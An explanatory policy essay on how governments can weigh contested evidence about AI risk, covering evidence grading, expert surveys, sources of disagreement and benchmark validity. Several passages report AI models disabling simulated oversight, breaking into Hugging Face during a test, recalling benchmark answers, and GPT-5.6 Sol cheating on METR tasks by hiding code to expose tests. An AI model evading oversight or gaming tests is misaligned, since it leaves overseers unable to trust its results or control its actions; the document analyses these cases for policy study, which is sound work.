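# How governments use contested evidence about AI risk

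## What counts as evidence in policy, and why AI risk is a hard case

Evidence-based policymaking means basing public decisions on the systematic use of research, with stated rules for what counts as good evidence. The idea began in medicine and spread to most areas of government. Governments now want to apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), especially to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Qualified experts disagree about how dangerous these models are. Much of the research is new and incomplete, and much of it comes from the companies that governments would be regulating.

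### From medicine to government

Around 1990, some physicians began to argue that doctors relied too heavily on habit and authority. David Eddy, an American physician and mathematician, was the first to publish the term "evidence-based". David Sackett, who had founded Canada's first department of clinical epidemiology at McMaster University, helped turn the idea into a way of practising medicine. The best-known tool of evidence-based medicine is a ranking of study designs, with expert opinion at the bottom. Observational studies, which compare people who happened to receive a treatment with people who did not, rank above expert opinion. Randomised controlled trials rank higher still because researchers assign the treatment by chance, so that on average the groups differ only in the treatment. Systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question by a fixed method, rank highest.

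A bare ranking is crude, since a tiny and badly run trial can be worth less than a large, careful observational study. Reviewers in health care therefore mostly use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system for rating how certain a body of evidence is. *Facilitating healthcare decisions by assessing the certainty in the evidence* sets out the steps. Reviewers fix a question and the outcomes that matter to patients, then rate the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Five problems can pull a rating down:

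- risk of bias in the studies
- conflicting results that nobody can explain
- imprecise estimates, often from small samples
- indirect evidence, such as a study of a different population or outcome
- publication bias, the tendency of unwelcome results to stay in the drawer

Observational evidence can also move up, for instance when the effect is very large or when it grows with the dose.

The GRADE Working Group defines certainty as the "extent of our confidence that the estimates of the effect are correct", a phrase that *Assessing causality in epidemiology* repeats. A low rating is therefore compatible with a real and serious effect. It means that further research is likely to change the estimate. *Non-randomised evaluations of strategies to increase participant retention in randomised controlled trials* states this explicitly, and all its ratings had to start at low because none of the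 available studies was randomised. Some critics dispute GRADE's practice of starting randomised trials at a higher rating.

That dispute matters more outside medicine. The standard for "evidence-based" policy has always varied across government. Nobody can randomise a country's interest rate, so economic policymakers accept theoretical models and macroeconomic forecasts alongside data, though few drug regulators would.

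Evidence in policy can support two different claims: that a harm exists, and that a given policy would reduce it. Supporting the second claim requires comparing the policy with at least one alternative. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the review of research that governments commissioned after their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, gives an example. Fake videos deceive people, and warning labels are one possible remedy. In one study, labels raised participants' accuracy at spotting AI-generated videos from 10.7% to 21.6%, but most participants still missed the fakes.

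### Who handles the evidence

Legislators hear witnesses and vote on broad statutes, and agencies then write the detailed rules and collect data. In the United States, the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act, in force since 2019, requires federal agencies to write evidence-building plans, share nonsensitive data with researchers and appoint an evaluation officer. Advisory committees bring in outsiders to read the research and make proposals. For example, the US National AI Advisory Committee has proposed a database for reports of harm from AI.

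State AI institutes are new. The United Kingdom set up what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023, and several countries followed; the American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their staff test AI models themselves, so they produce evidence as well as read it. Elsewhere in government, technical skills are often limited. Bengio and colleagues report that some institutions struggle to build enough technical capacity to engage with AI research.

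### Why AI risk strains this system

A drug stays the same while researchers study it, but AI developers replace their models within months, so a finding about last year's model may have little bearing on this year's. One measure of this pace is the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete, counted in the time a human would need. Bengio and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR, a research group that tracks the measure, reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. If a study takes a year from design to publication, then at the slower rate the newest models at publication can complete tasks about three times as long as the studied models could. At the faster rate, the tasks are more than ten times as long.

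Some early evidence about AI and biological weapons has already gone out of date. Researchers in this area run uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without an AI model. Early studies found small effects or none, but better models soon replaced the ones they had tested. A later study found that models without the relevant safeguards helped people substantially on tasks that stand in for acquiring a weapon. An official who had treated the early results as settled would have been wrong within a couple of years. Legislation is even slower to change, because a major statute usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

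Some of the feared harms, such as AI systems escaping human control, have also never happened, so no one can compute their rate from past cases as an insurer can for fires. Experiments can't always provide the missing evidence, because a study of real weapons development could break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention. Researchers therefore use harmless substitutes, such as culturing low-risk bacteria.

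Developers know what they trained a model on, what went wrong during development and how it scored on internal tests, but they keep much of this private. Some of their reasons are legitimate, such as protecting trade secrets and the security of the model. Companies also use internal systems more capable than anything they sell. An outside laboratory cannot easily repeat the work, because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

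Finally, no settled body certifies findings about AI in the way that GRADE panels rate medical evidence. The International AI Safety Report comes closest, but it relies on its writers' own judgement of which sources are sound. Applying GRADE to a randomised uplift study on biological weapons shows why nobody has simply borrowed the medical scale. The evidence would start at high, then probably drop one level for indirectness, because the participants worked on a harmless substitute, and another for imprecision if there were only a few dozen of them. The study would be rated low even before the reviewer considered the model's age, although it might be the best study that the law allows.

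### Known odds, unknown odds and different values

Arguments about AI risk often conflate three kinds of problem that call for different remedies. Since Frank Knight in 1921, economists have separated risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. The error rate of an AI system that reads one type of medical scan is a matter of risk, because testers can run the system on thousands of scans, count the mistakes and multiply the rate by the harm a mistake causes.

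That sum is little help when the probability is very uncertain. Suppose a harm would cost £10 billion, and one group of experts puts its chance at 1 in 10,000 while another puts it at 1 in 10. The expected loss is then either £1 million or £1 billion, so a safeguard costing £50 million could be far too expensive or well worth buying. AI experts disagree in a similar way. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded that some experts thought severe dangers were decades away while others expected them within a few years, and that they interpreted the same evidence differently. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) traced part of the disagreement to different expectations about how far society would act to limit the risks. This makes the estimates unusually hard to use, because a forecaster who expects strong rules may give a low probability,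 which a minister may then take as a reason not to make rules.

People can also agree on the odds and still disagree about what matters. Many AI tools for biology are free for anyone to download, and they speed up medical research but could also be misused. Two advisers who accept the same estimates of those effects may disagree about whether faster cures matter more than protection from a rare catastrophe. More data will not settle that disagreement, and a scientific panel has no special authority over it, so the decision belongs to elected politicians.

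### The evidence dilemma

AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Bengio and colleagues call the problem this creates the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do nothing or cause harm, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious damage. The *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published in July 2026, gives a sharper version, warning that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed. That warning covers the harm from delay but not the harm from bad early rules, so it tends to favour acting sooner. Neither version specifies how strong the evidence of a risk must be to justify a given kind of government action, and people who accept the dilemma still disagree about this evidentiary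 standard.

The dilemma is also much worse for some risks than for others. The table lists the main risks from best to least documented, based on what Bengio and colleagues found in research published before December 2025.

| Risk | What researchers have found | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and abusive imagery | Criminals have used cloned voices and faked video to steal money. In a survey of over 16,000 people in 10 countries, 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. | How common and how costly these harms are |
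| Unreliable output | AI errors have led to false citations in legal briefs, medical misdiagnoses and financial losses. | When failures will occur, especially in agents that act on their own |
| AI-aided cyberattack | Criminal and state-sponsored groups use AI in their operations. | Whether AI has made attacks more frequent or more severe overall |
| AI-aided biological attack | One model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. | Whether such help gets a novice past the material obstacles |
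| Large labour effects | Studies in the US and Denmark found no effect on overall employment. Several others found declines among early-career workers in exposed jobs. | Whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people |
| Loss of control | In laboratory tests, models disabled simulated oversight. | How likely it is, and whether laboratory behaviour carries over to real use |

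Even in the top row, researchers have shown that the harm is real but not how large it is. Most of the evidence comes from incident databases and journalists, and victims of fraud or sexual abuse often stay silent out of embarrassment or fear. A legislator can therefore be sure that the problem exists but have no baseline for judging a new law. Bias and privacy violations are missing from the table because the 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves those harms to other assessments. Their absence is not a sign of how strong the evidence is.

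The evidence that AI helps attackers carry out cyberattacks has grown stronger. The 2024 interim report listed AI-enabled hacking among the dangers whose likelihood researchers debated. By late 2025, one developer had reported that an attacker used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion. It remains hard to establish whether AI is causing more attacks, because a rise in recorded attacks may reflect better detection. The reviewers also knew of no real attack that an AI system had carried out from start to finish, though an adviser would need to check this against the incidents of 2026 before repeating it. The report's writers conceded, in an opinion piece quoted in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), that the field moves too fast for a single annual report.

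The dispute over biological attacks is about marginal risk, the risk an AI system adds beyond what existing tools such as search engines already make possible. Dangerous information has long been available online, so a model that recites it may add almost no risk, while one that explains why an experiment failed may add a good deal. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out meaningful help to novices, which is a weaker claim than having found such help. Sceptics point out that getting equipment and regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures remain hard however much advice someone has. Some companies measure a new model's added risk against AI models already on the market as well as against older technology. If each release adds only a little risk to the one before, every release can pass that test while the total risk keeps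 rising.

Economists have plenty of data on jobs today but disagree about how AI will affect them in the future. Those who expect modest effects generally assume that AI will leave many tasks to people, or that new kinds of work will appear, as they did after earlier waves of automation. Those who fear a large fall in wages and employment assume that AI will surpass people at nearly everything. Both sides can accept today's employment figures, so the disagreement can't be resolved with those figures.

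Loss of control has the thinnest evidence and, on some accounts, the highest stakes. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Experts disagree about whether such scenarios are plausible, and some take human extinction seriously as a possible outcome. The reviewers judged that the systems of 2025 lacked the necessary capabilities, though relevant skills were improving. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", citing early signs of deception and of models recognising when they are being tested. Those signs come largely from experiments. In the oversight case in the table, for instance, researchers had told the model to reach its goal "at all costs", so the result shows what a model can do under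 that instruction, but not how often it would do so otherwise.

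## Finding out what the experts disagree about

When one expert tells a minister that loss of control is likely and another calls it fantasy, the minister will want to know who is right. The adviser's first job is to find where the experts' reasoning diverges. They may dispute a measurement, mean different things by "catastrophe", or accept the same evidence but disagree about how much is needed to justify a warning. More research helps with only some of these disagreements.

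### Five sources of disagreement

Disputes about facts are the easiest to handle. If two advisers disagree about whether a current model helps novices with laboratory work, one team can test it and a second can repeat the test. A government can pay for both tests and require the developer to give the testers access to the model. Even then, people who accept the result may disagree about what follows from it. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. METR wanted their predictions because measurements of AI's ability to do AI research were improving, but people still disagreed widely about the implications.

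Disputes about definitions are easy to miss but take little work to fix. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can mean human extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and that no standard method exists for estimating its probability. One expert's 10% and another's 2% may therefore be estimates of different outcomes. The remedy is to write down a definition with thresholds and ask both experts again. A department should settle the definition before it asks for advice, because changing it after the estimates arrive looks like an attempt to get a preferred answer.

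Advisers who agree on the facts can still have different causal models, or accounts of what leads to what. Two advisers may accept that AI now writes most of the code at AI companies, but one may expect this to speed up progress enormously while the other expects slow experiments and scarce computing power to hold progress back. Research on the disputed link can narrow the disagreement. An official can also ask each adviser to name something they expect to see within two years that the other does not.

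Disputes about standards of proof concern how much evidence a claim needs before anyone should take it seriously. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, borrows a distinction from the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt. People with an engineering approach start from failures in existing systems, while those with a philosophical approach reason about what very advanced systems would do, even if none exist yet. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, accepts that some programs can already propose and test improvements to themselves, but denies that this demonstrates a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues from preliminary evidence that such an acceleration could happen. These claims can both be true,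 because Klainerman's is about what researchers have demonstrated and the paper's is about what is possible. The two sides can make progress if they agree, before the next result comes in, on what result would be enough evidence. A government can't impose a standard of proof on scientists, but it can publish the one it will use.

The remaining source of disagreement is values, which are often obscured by causal claims. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares the views of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio on jobs. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread and whether displaced workers will recover without help, and evidence could change either view. They also disagree about whether a transition that benefits people on average calls for urgent action to help those it harms. Koçak and colleagues recommend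 reframing or negotiation for value disputes like this one. A government can at least list the value questions separately so that ministers do not mistake them for scientific ones.

### How far apart the estimates are

Two repeated surveys supply many of the numbers in this debate. One, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its questions about dates appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and its questions about disasters appear in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article gives the disaster estimates. AI Impacts, a research group, runs the other survey, which has polled authors at leading AI venues since 2016. Its latest results came out in September 2026, but *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*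 (2026), a Hungarian news report from Portfolio, says the answers date from December 2024. The table also includes a panel run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

| Survey and date of answers | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP, April–May 2026 | If most of the panel agrees before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, in what year will that happen? | Median expert 2050, median superforecaster 2047 |
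| AI Impacts, December 2024, 1,580 researchers | When will there be a 50% chance of AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people? | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, same survey | When will there be a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation? | 2098 |
| LEAP, late spring 2026 | How likely is an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population? | Median expert 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100. Median superforecaster 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4% |
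| AI Impacts, December 2024 | How likely is future AI to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| MIT panel, late 2025, 272 experts | How likely is each of 24 AI risks to cause a catastrophe by 2030? | Above 10% for 18 of the 24 |

The estimates range widely around the medians. When AI Impacts combined three versions of its extinction question, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The LEAP experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it happens by 2039 and a 75% chance that it happens by 2065.

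### How wording moves the answers

The two AI Impacts dates, 2042 and 2098, are 56 years apart, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Portfolio reports that the survey's authors are unsure why the gap is so large. Anyone who quotes 2042 to a legislature without mentioning 2098 is favoring one estimate over the other, perhaps without knowing it.

The estimates of catastrophe differ even more. The MIT panel's estimates for 2030 exceed 10% for most risks, while the LEAP experts' estimate is 0.3%. But the MIT panel counted anything that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a very costly wave of cyberattacks would qualify. LEAP's threshold was roughly 800 million deaths. The two panels may disagree much less than their estimates suggest, but nobody can tell until the same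 people answer both questions.

Definitions of "AGI" vary just as much. LEAP's strict definition requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks involved, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In October 2026 the news outlet Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers about AGI, defined as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, 22.3% answered that AGI already exists.

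LEAP's AGI date also reflects what panellists expect of one another, because they had to predict when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Someone who expects the technology early but thinks colleagues will be slow to acknowledge it should therefore give a late year. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, LEAP's organisers revised an earlier report after readers objected to how it had presented a similar question.

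### How the choice of people moves the answers

AI Impacts sent its latest survey to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% of recipients replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws its list from. People can also decline because they object to the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he declined to take part in the 2023 round after reading the questions, because many of them took an "existential-risk perspective". If many like-minded researchers did the same, the results overstate concern.

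AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to think that worried activists are unlikely to be driving the figure. The survey invitation does not mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median 5% chance of extinction or a similar outcome, the same as the whole sample that year. But this also means that some of the estimates came from people who had barely considered the subject. AI Impacts itself recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates that justify closer study.

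LEAP surveys take longer to complete than the AI Impacts questionnaire, which takes about 15 minutes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that panellists spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Thinking for longer may improve the answers, but the time required also limits the panel to people willing to give it.

In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also cites, only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. This is consistent with a median estimate of 10%, because a person can think a disaster has a one-in-ten chance over the long run and still worry more about disinformation this year.

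The people who forecast on public platforms such as Metaculus change over time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* points out that an aggregate date can therefore move even if nobody has changed their mind, so it tracks named individuals instead. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures, pushed their AGI dates later during 2025 and then brought them forward in 2026. Their group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports only a slight further shortening. An official who follows a platform's date should check how many people contributed to it and whether they are the same people as last year.

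### Studies of why experts disagree

To find what causes disagreement, Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and 2026. They sorted the premises into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and values. They then paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments and searched for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if every other disagreement in the pair were resolved.

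In arguments about existential risk, 40% of the root disagreements were about causal claims, 26% about forecasts and 11% about values. Only 19% were about current facts, although current facts made up 39% of the premises. Forecasts had a larger share in arguments about jobs, at 48%. In arguments about AI companions, values accounted for about a third of the disagreements, but that sample was too small to be sure of the difference.

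If these proportions hold more widely, a government that only collects more facts about today's models will not address most of the dispute over existential risk. But they may not hold, because podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the reasons they give in public may differ from their private ones. Human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 extracted arguments they checked, but language models also judged which premises clashed. The scheme also has no category for standards of proof, so any disputes about them must be under other labels.

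To survey experts, Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a major machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, and the other saw future AI as an agent that would develop drives of its own. The clusters overlapped. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both.

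Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. In his survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, or about 5% of the variation in answers, and people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field also gave participants short articles to read, some of them alarming, and found no clear effect on their opinions.

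### What happened when the two sides talked

AI specialists and general forecasters disagreed widely in a forecasting tournament in summer 2022, so its organisers recruited 22 people from the two sides for an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree. It ran in April and May 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

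The participants read and debated each other's arguments and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change the view of at least one side. To find a crux, the organisers ask each person how likely an event is, and then what they would believe about the catastrophe if the event happened and if it did not. A good crux has an uncertain answer, and learning that answer brings the two sides closer.

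One of the best cruxes due to resolve by 2030 was whether METR, or a body like it, would find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown without human help. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer would close about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty. Arithmetic limits how much any such question can be expected to narrow the gap. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12%, and would raise that to 2% after an alarming result, can't consistently give that result more than a 6% chance, because 6% of 2% is 0.12%. The crux was also ambiguous. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked whether replication meant starting new copies when one is shut off, or breaking into secured computing clusters, which is much harder.

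Neither group moved far towards the other. The journalist Dylan Matthews reasonably inferred that the dispute can't be explained by a lack of information or of exposure to the other side, since weeks of both changed the participants' views so little. This counts against Field's explanation, although 22 people chosen for their disagreement can't represent a whole profession, and they met well before the AI incidents of 2026. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration* (Rosenberg, 2025) gives a peer-reviewed account.

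The groups were much closer when asked about severe harms over the next thousand years, including a major fall in population or very low well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. This result, which 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also highlights, suggests that a good part of the dispute is about speed. People who expect the same trouble, but disagree about whether it will come in 50 years or 500, may want very different things from a government today.

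### A worked example

Take the claim that advanced AI could escape human control within ten years. As it stands, the claim is too vague to test. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. On a loose reading, escape has already happened. On the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, control must also be impossible or extremely costly to regain, and the incident does not qualify. The strict version breaks into five steps:

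1. Within ten years, developers build AI that matches experts at most intellectual work.
2. Companies or governments let such systems act with considerable freedom.
3. At least one system pursues goals that its operators reject, and resists correction.
4. Safeguards and countermeasures fail to stop it.
5. Nobody can restore control at an acceptable cost.

Koçak and colleagues map the arguments of two people at opposite ends of the debate from separate interviews. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, calls the catastrophic risks overstated, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argues that nobody can control superintelligent AI permanently. Both men treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology.

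LeCun and Yampolskiy may disagree about the first step, but other people have disagreed about it more sharply. Klainerman doubts that self-improving programs are evidence of runaway progress, whereas *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* predicts that AI will automate most AI research within a few years. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree least about the second step, since LeCun imagines people relying on AI assistants that deal with other AI systems for them.

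On the third step, Yampolskiy argues that permanent safety would require extremely complex software to run without a single bug for a century or more. Many optimists reply that AI need not have a drive to survive, because it is a product of engineering rather than evolution. Another weakness is that Yampolskiy's argument supports the conclusion that control will fail eventually, but provides little evidence about whether it will fail in the next ten years.

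LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree most sharply at the fourth step. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for defences to keep up, as they have with earlier technologies, and he compares a personal AI assistant that blocks hostile systems to a spam filter. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep modifying themselves and to hide parts of their code elsewhere. According to Koçak and colleagues, if the two agreed about whether safety measures can keep pace, four of their other disagreements would disappear. They also disagree at the fifth step, where LeCun thinks many well-behaved AI systems could contain a failure and Yampolskiy thinks there would be no second chance.

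Numbers make it easier to see which step matters most. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly splits the probability of catastrophe into four components, using rough values chosen to match public estimates, which range from zero (LeCun) to almost 100% (Yampolskiy). The figures below are invented and don't represent either man's views. Each is the probability of a step if all the steps above it have happened.

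| Step | Concerned expert | Sceptical expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Expert-level AI within ten years | 80% | 30% |
| 2. Freedom to act | 90% | 80% |
| 3. Rejected goals and resistance | 70% | 30% |
| 4. Safeguards fail | 60% | 10% |
| 5. Control is not recoverable | 70% | 20% |
| All five multiplied | 21% | 0.14% |

The experts' totals differ by a factor of about 150, although no single step differs by more than a factor of six, because moderate disagreements at several steps multiply. If the sceptic accepted the concerned expert's figure for safeguards, the sceptic's total would rise only from 0.14% to 0.86%. This is one way that resolving a good crux can close little of a gap. The table can also help in choosing which research to fund. A government with money for one study would learn more from testing whether safeguards hold than from asking whether companies will give AI agents freedom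 to act, because the two experts nearly agree on the second question.

This method can understate the risk, however. People tend to estimate each step without assuming that the earlier ones have occurred, which makes the later figures too low. Adding steps also lowers the total, so ten steps at 90% each multiply to 35%. And a chain covers a single route, so it leaves out any other way in which people might lose control. An adviser should therefore ask each expert for an overall probability before showing them the steps, and then ask them to explain any difference between that figure and the product of their estimates for each step.

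## Judging how much a technical result shows

A government that pays for a test of a model's safeguards will receive a number, such as the share of dangerous requests that the model refused. The number may be accurate and still be weak evidence about the risk. The testers may have chosen easy requests, or the model may have recognised the test and behaved better than usual. An official who can't repeat the test can still check how well its result supports the claim based on it.

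### Matching the claim to the test

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, recommends asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. People can measure some things directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, but a claim about an abstract quality such as intelligence needs an extra argument that the test reflects that quality.

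The brief examines GPQA, a well-known benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and experts with doctorates get only 65% right. Some developers have cited high scores as proof of graduate-level scientific reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues find that a high score mostly supports a much narrower claim, that the model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. To show that it can answer questions in specialised science more generally, a developer would also need to test it on other fields, such as medicine, and on some questions that require open-ended answers. The claim about general reasoning is largely unsupported, because nobody has shown that GPQA scores correlate with success at logic puzzles or real graduate examinations.

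To judge the match, the brief uses five kinds of validity:

- content validity: the test covers all the relevant cases
- criterion validity: its scores agree with an established measure
- construct validity: it measures the intended quality, and not something else such as skill at taking tests
- external validity: the results carry over to other settings
- consequential validity: the test's designers have considered what happens when people interpret and use the scores

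The brief acknowledges that its gradings are subjective, and two careful officials could grade the same test differently. It also concentrates on exaggerated claims of ability, whereas a safety regulator also has to worry about underestimating ability. If a model scores badly on a test of dangerous skills, the result supports only the claim that it failed under those conditions, since someone with better prompts or tools might get more out of it. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act already uses benchmark performance to classify risk, so both errors have legal consequences. A poor test could lead regulators to restrict a safe model or clear an unsafe one.

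### Benchmarks with broken questions

Even a narrow claim fails if the test questions are faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems from open-source projects. The model receives the code and a description of the problem, and passes if its fix satisfies hidden automatic tests. After the benchmark's release in August 2024, companies routinely quoted scores on it when they launched models. OpenAI also used it to track abilities covered by its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks from its models.

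By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that one of its models could not reliably solve. The company's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these had serious faults. The most common fault was a test that required a detail the problem description never mentioned. In one case, the tests required a function with a particular name, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.

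The 59.4% figure is easy to misquote because it applies only to the 138 hard problems. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, barely above the best score at the time. Scores could also be too high. OpenAI probed three models from three different companies, and each could recall details of some problems or their official solutions, which it must have seen in training. Another OpenAI model solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve fairly. Because broken tests lower scores and remembered answers raise them, adding a fixed margin cannot correct a score.

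OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by humans judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, while a separate group of engineers judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

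If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved all the others. It may have passed some because they accept an incomplete fix, and others by copying. *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, an article in The Decoder, reports that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took their answers from the projects' edit histories. OpenAI has a stake in the results of its audits because its own models compete on these tests. But *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes an outsider's check of the full set that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, which is broadly consistent with OpenAI's estimate.

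A policymaker can conclude from the audits that a gap of a few points between two models on either benchmark means nothing, and that neither benchmark belongs in a legal threshold. The 57-point rise on SWE-Bench Pro is harder to dismiss, because broken tasks could account for at most about 30 of those points. Models probably improved a good deal at this kind of work, although copying may have inflated the rest of the gain.

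### One model with three time horizons

In June 2026 METR applied its measure of task length to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The main figure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. eWeek warns in *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) that the figure does not measure how long the model can run unattended. The estimate comes from over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

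Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR (2026) had tested with its usual software. In one task it hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depends on how the testers score these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
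|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

All three ways of scoring attempts in which a model cheats are defensible. Counting them as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding them avoids assuming the model would have failed, but removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes treats finding a loophole as equivalent to doing the job, and gives a figure far longer than any task in the set. METR does not regard any of the three results as a robust measurement.

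An official can reasonably conclude that Sol completes many software tasks that would take a person several hours, since even the most cautious reading has a lower limit of five hours. The results also show that Sol will exploit faults in a test. They can't support a precise ranking against other models or a decision that depends on an exact figure. If a law imposed extra duties on models with a time horizon above 24 hours, Sol would be exempt under METR's usual rule but covered under the other two rules.

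METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, so the conclusion is less independent than it may appear. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review, but warns readers against treating the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

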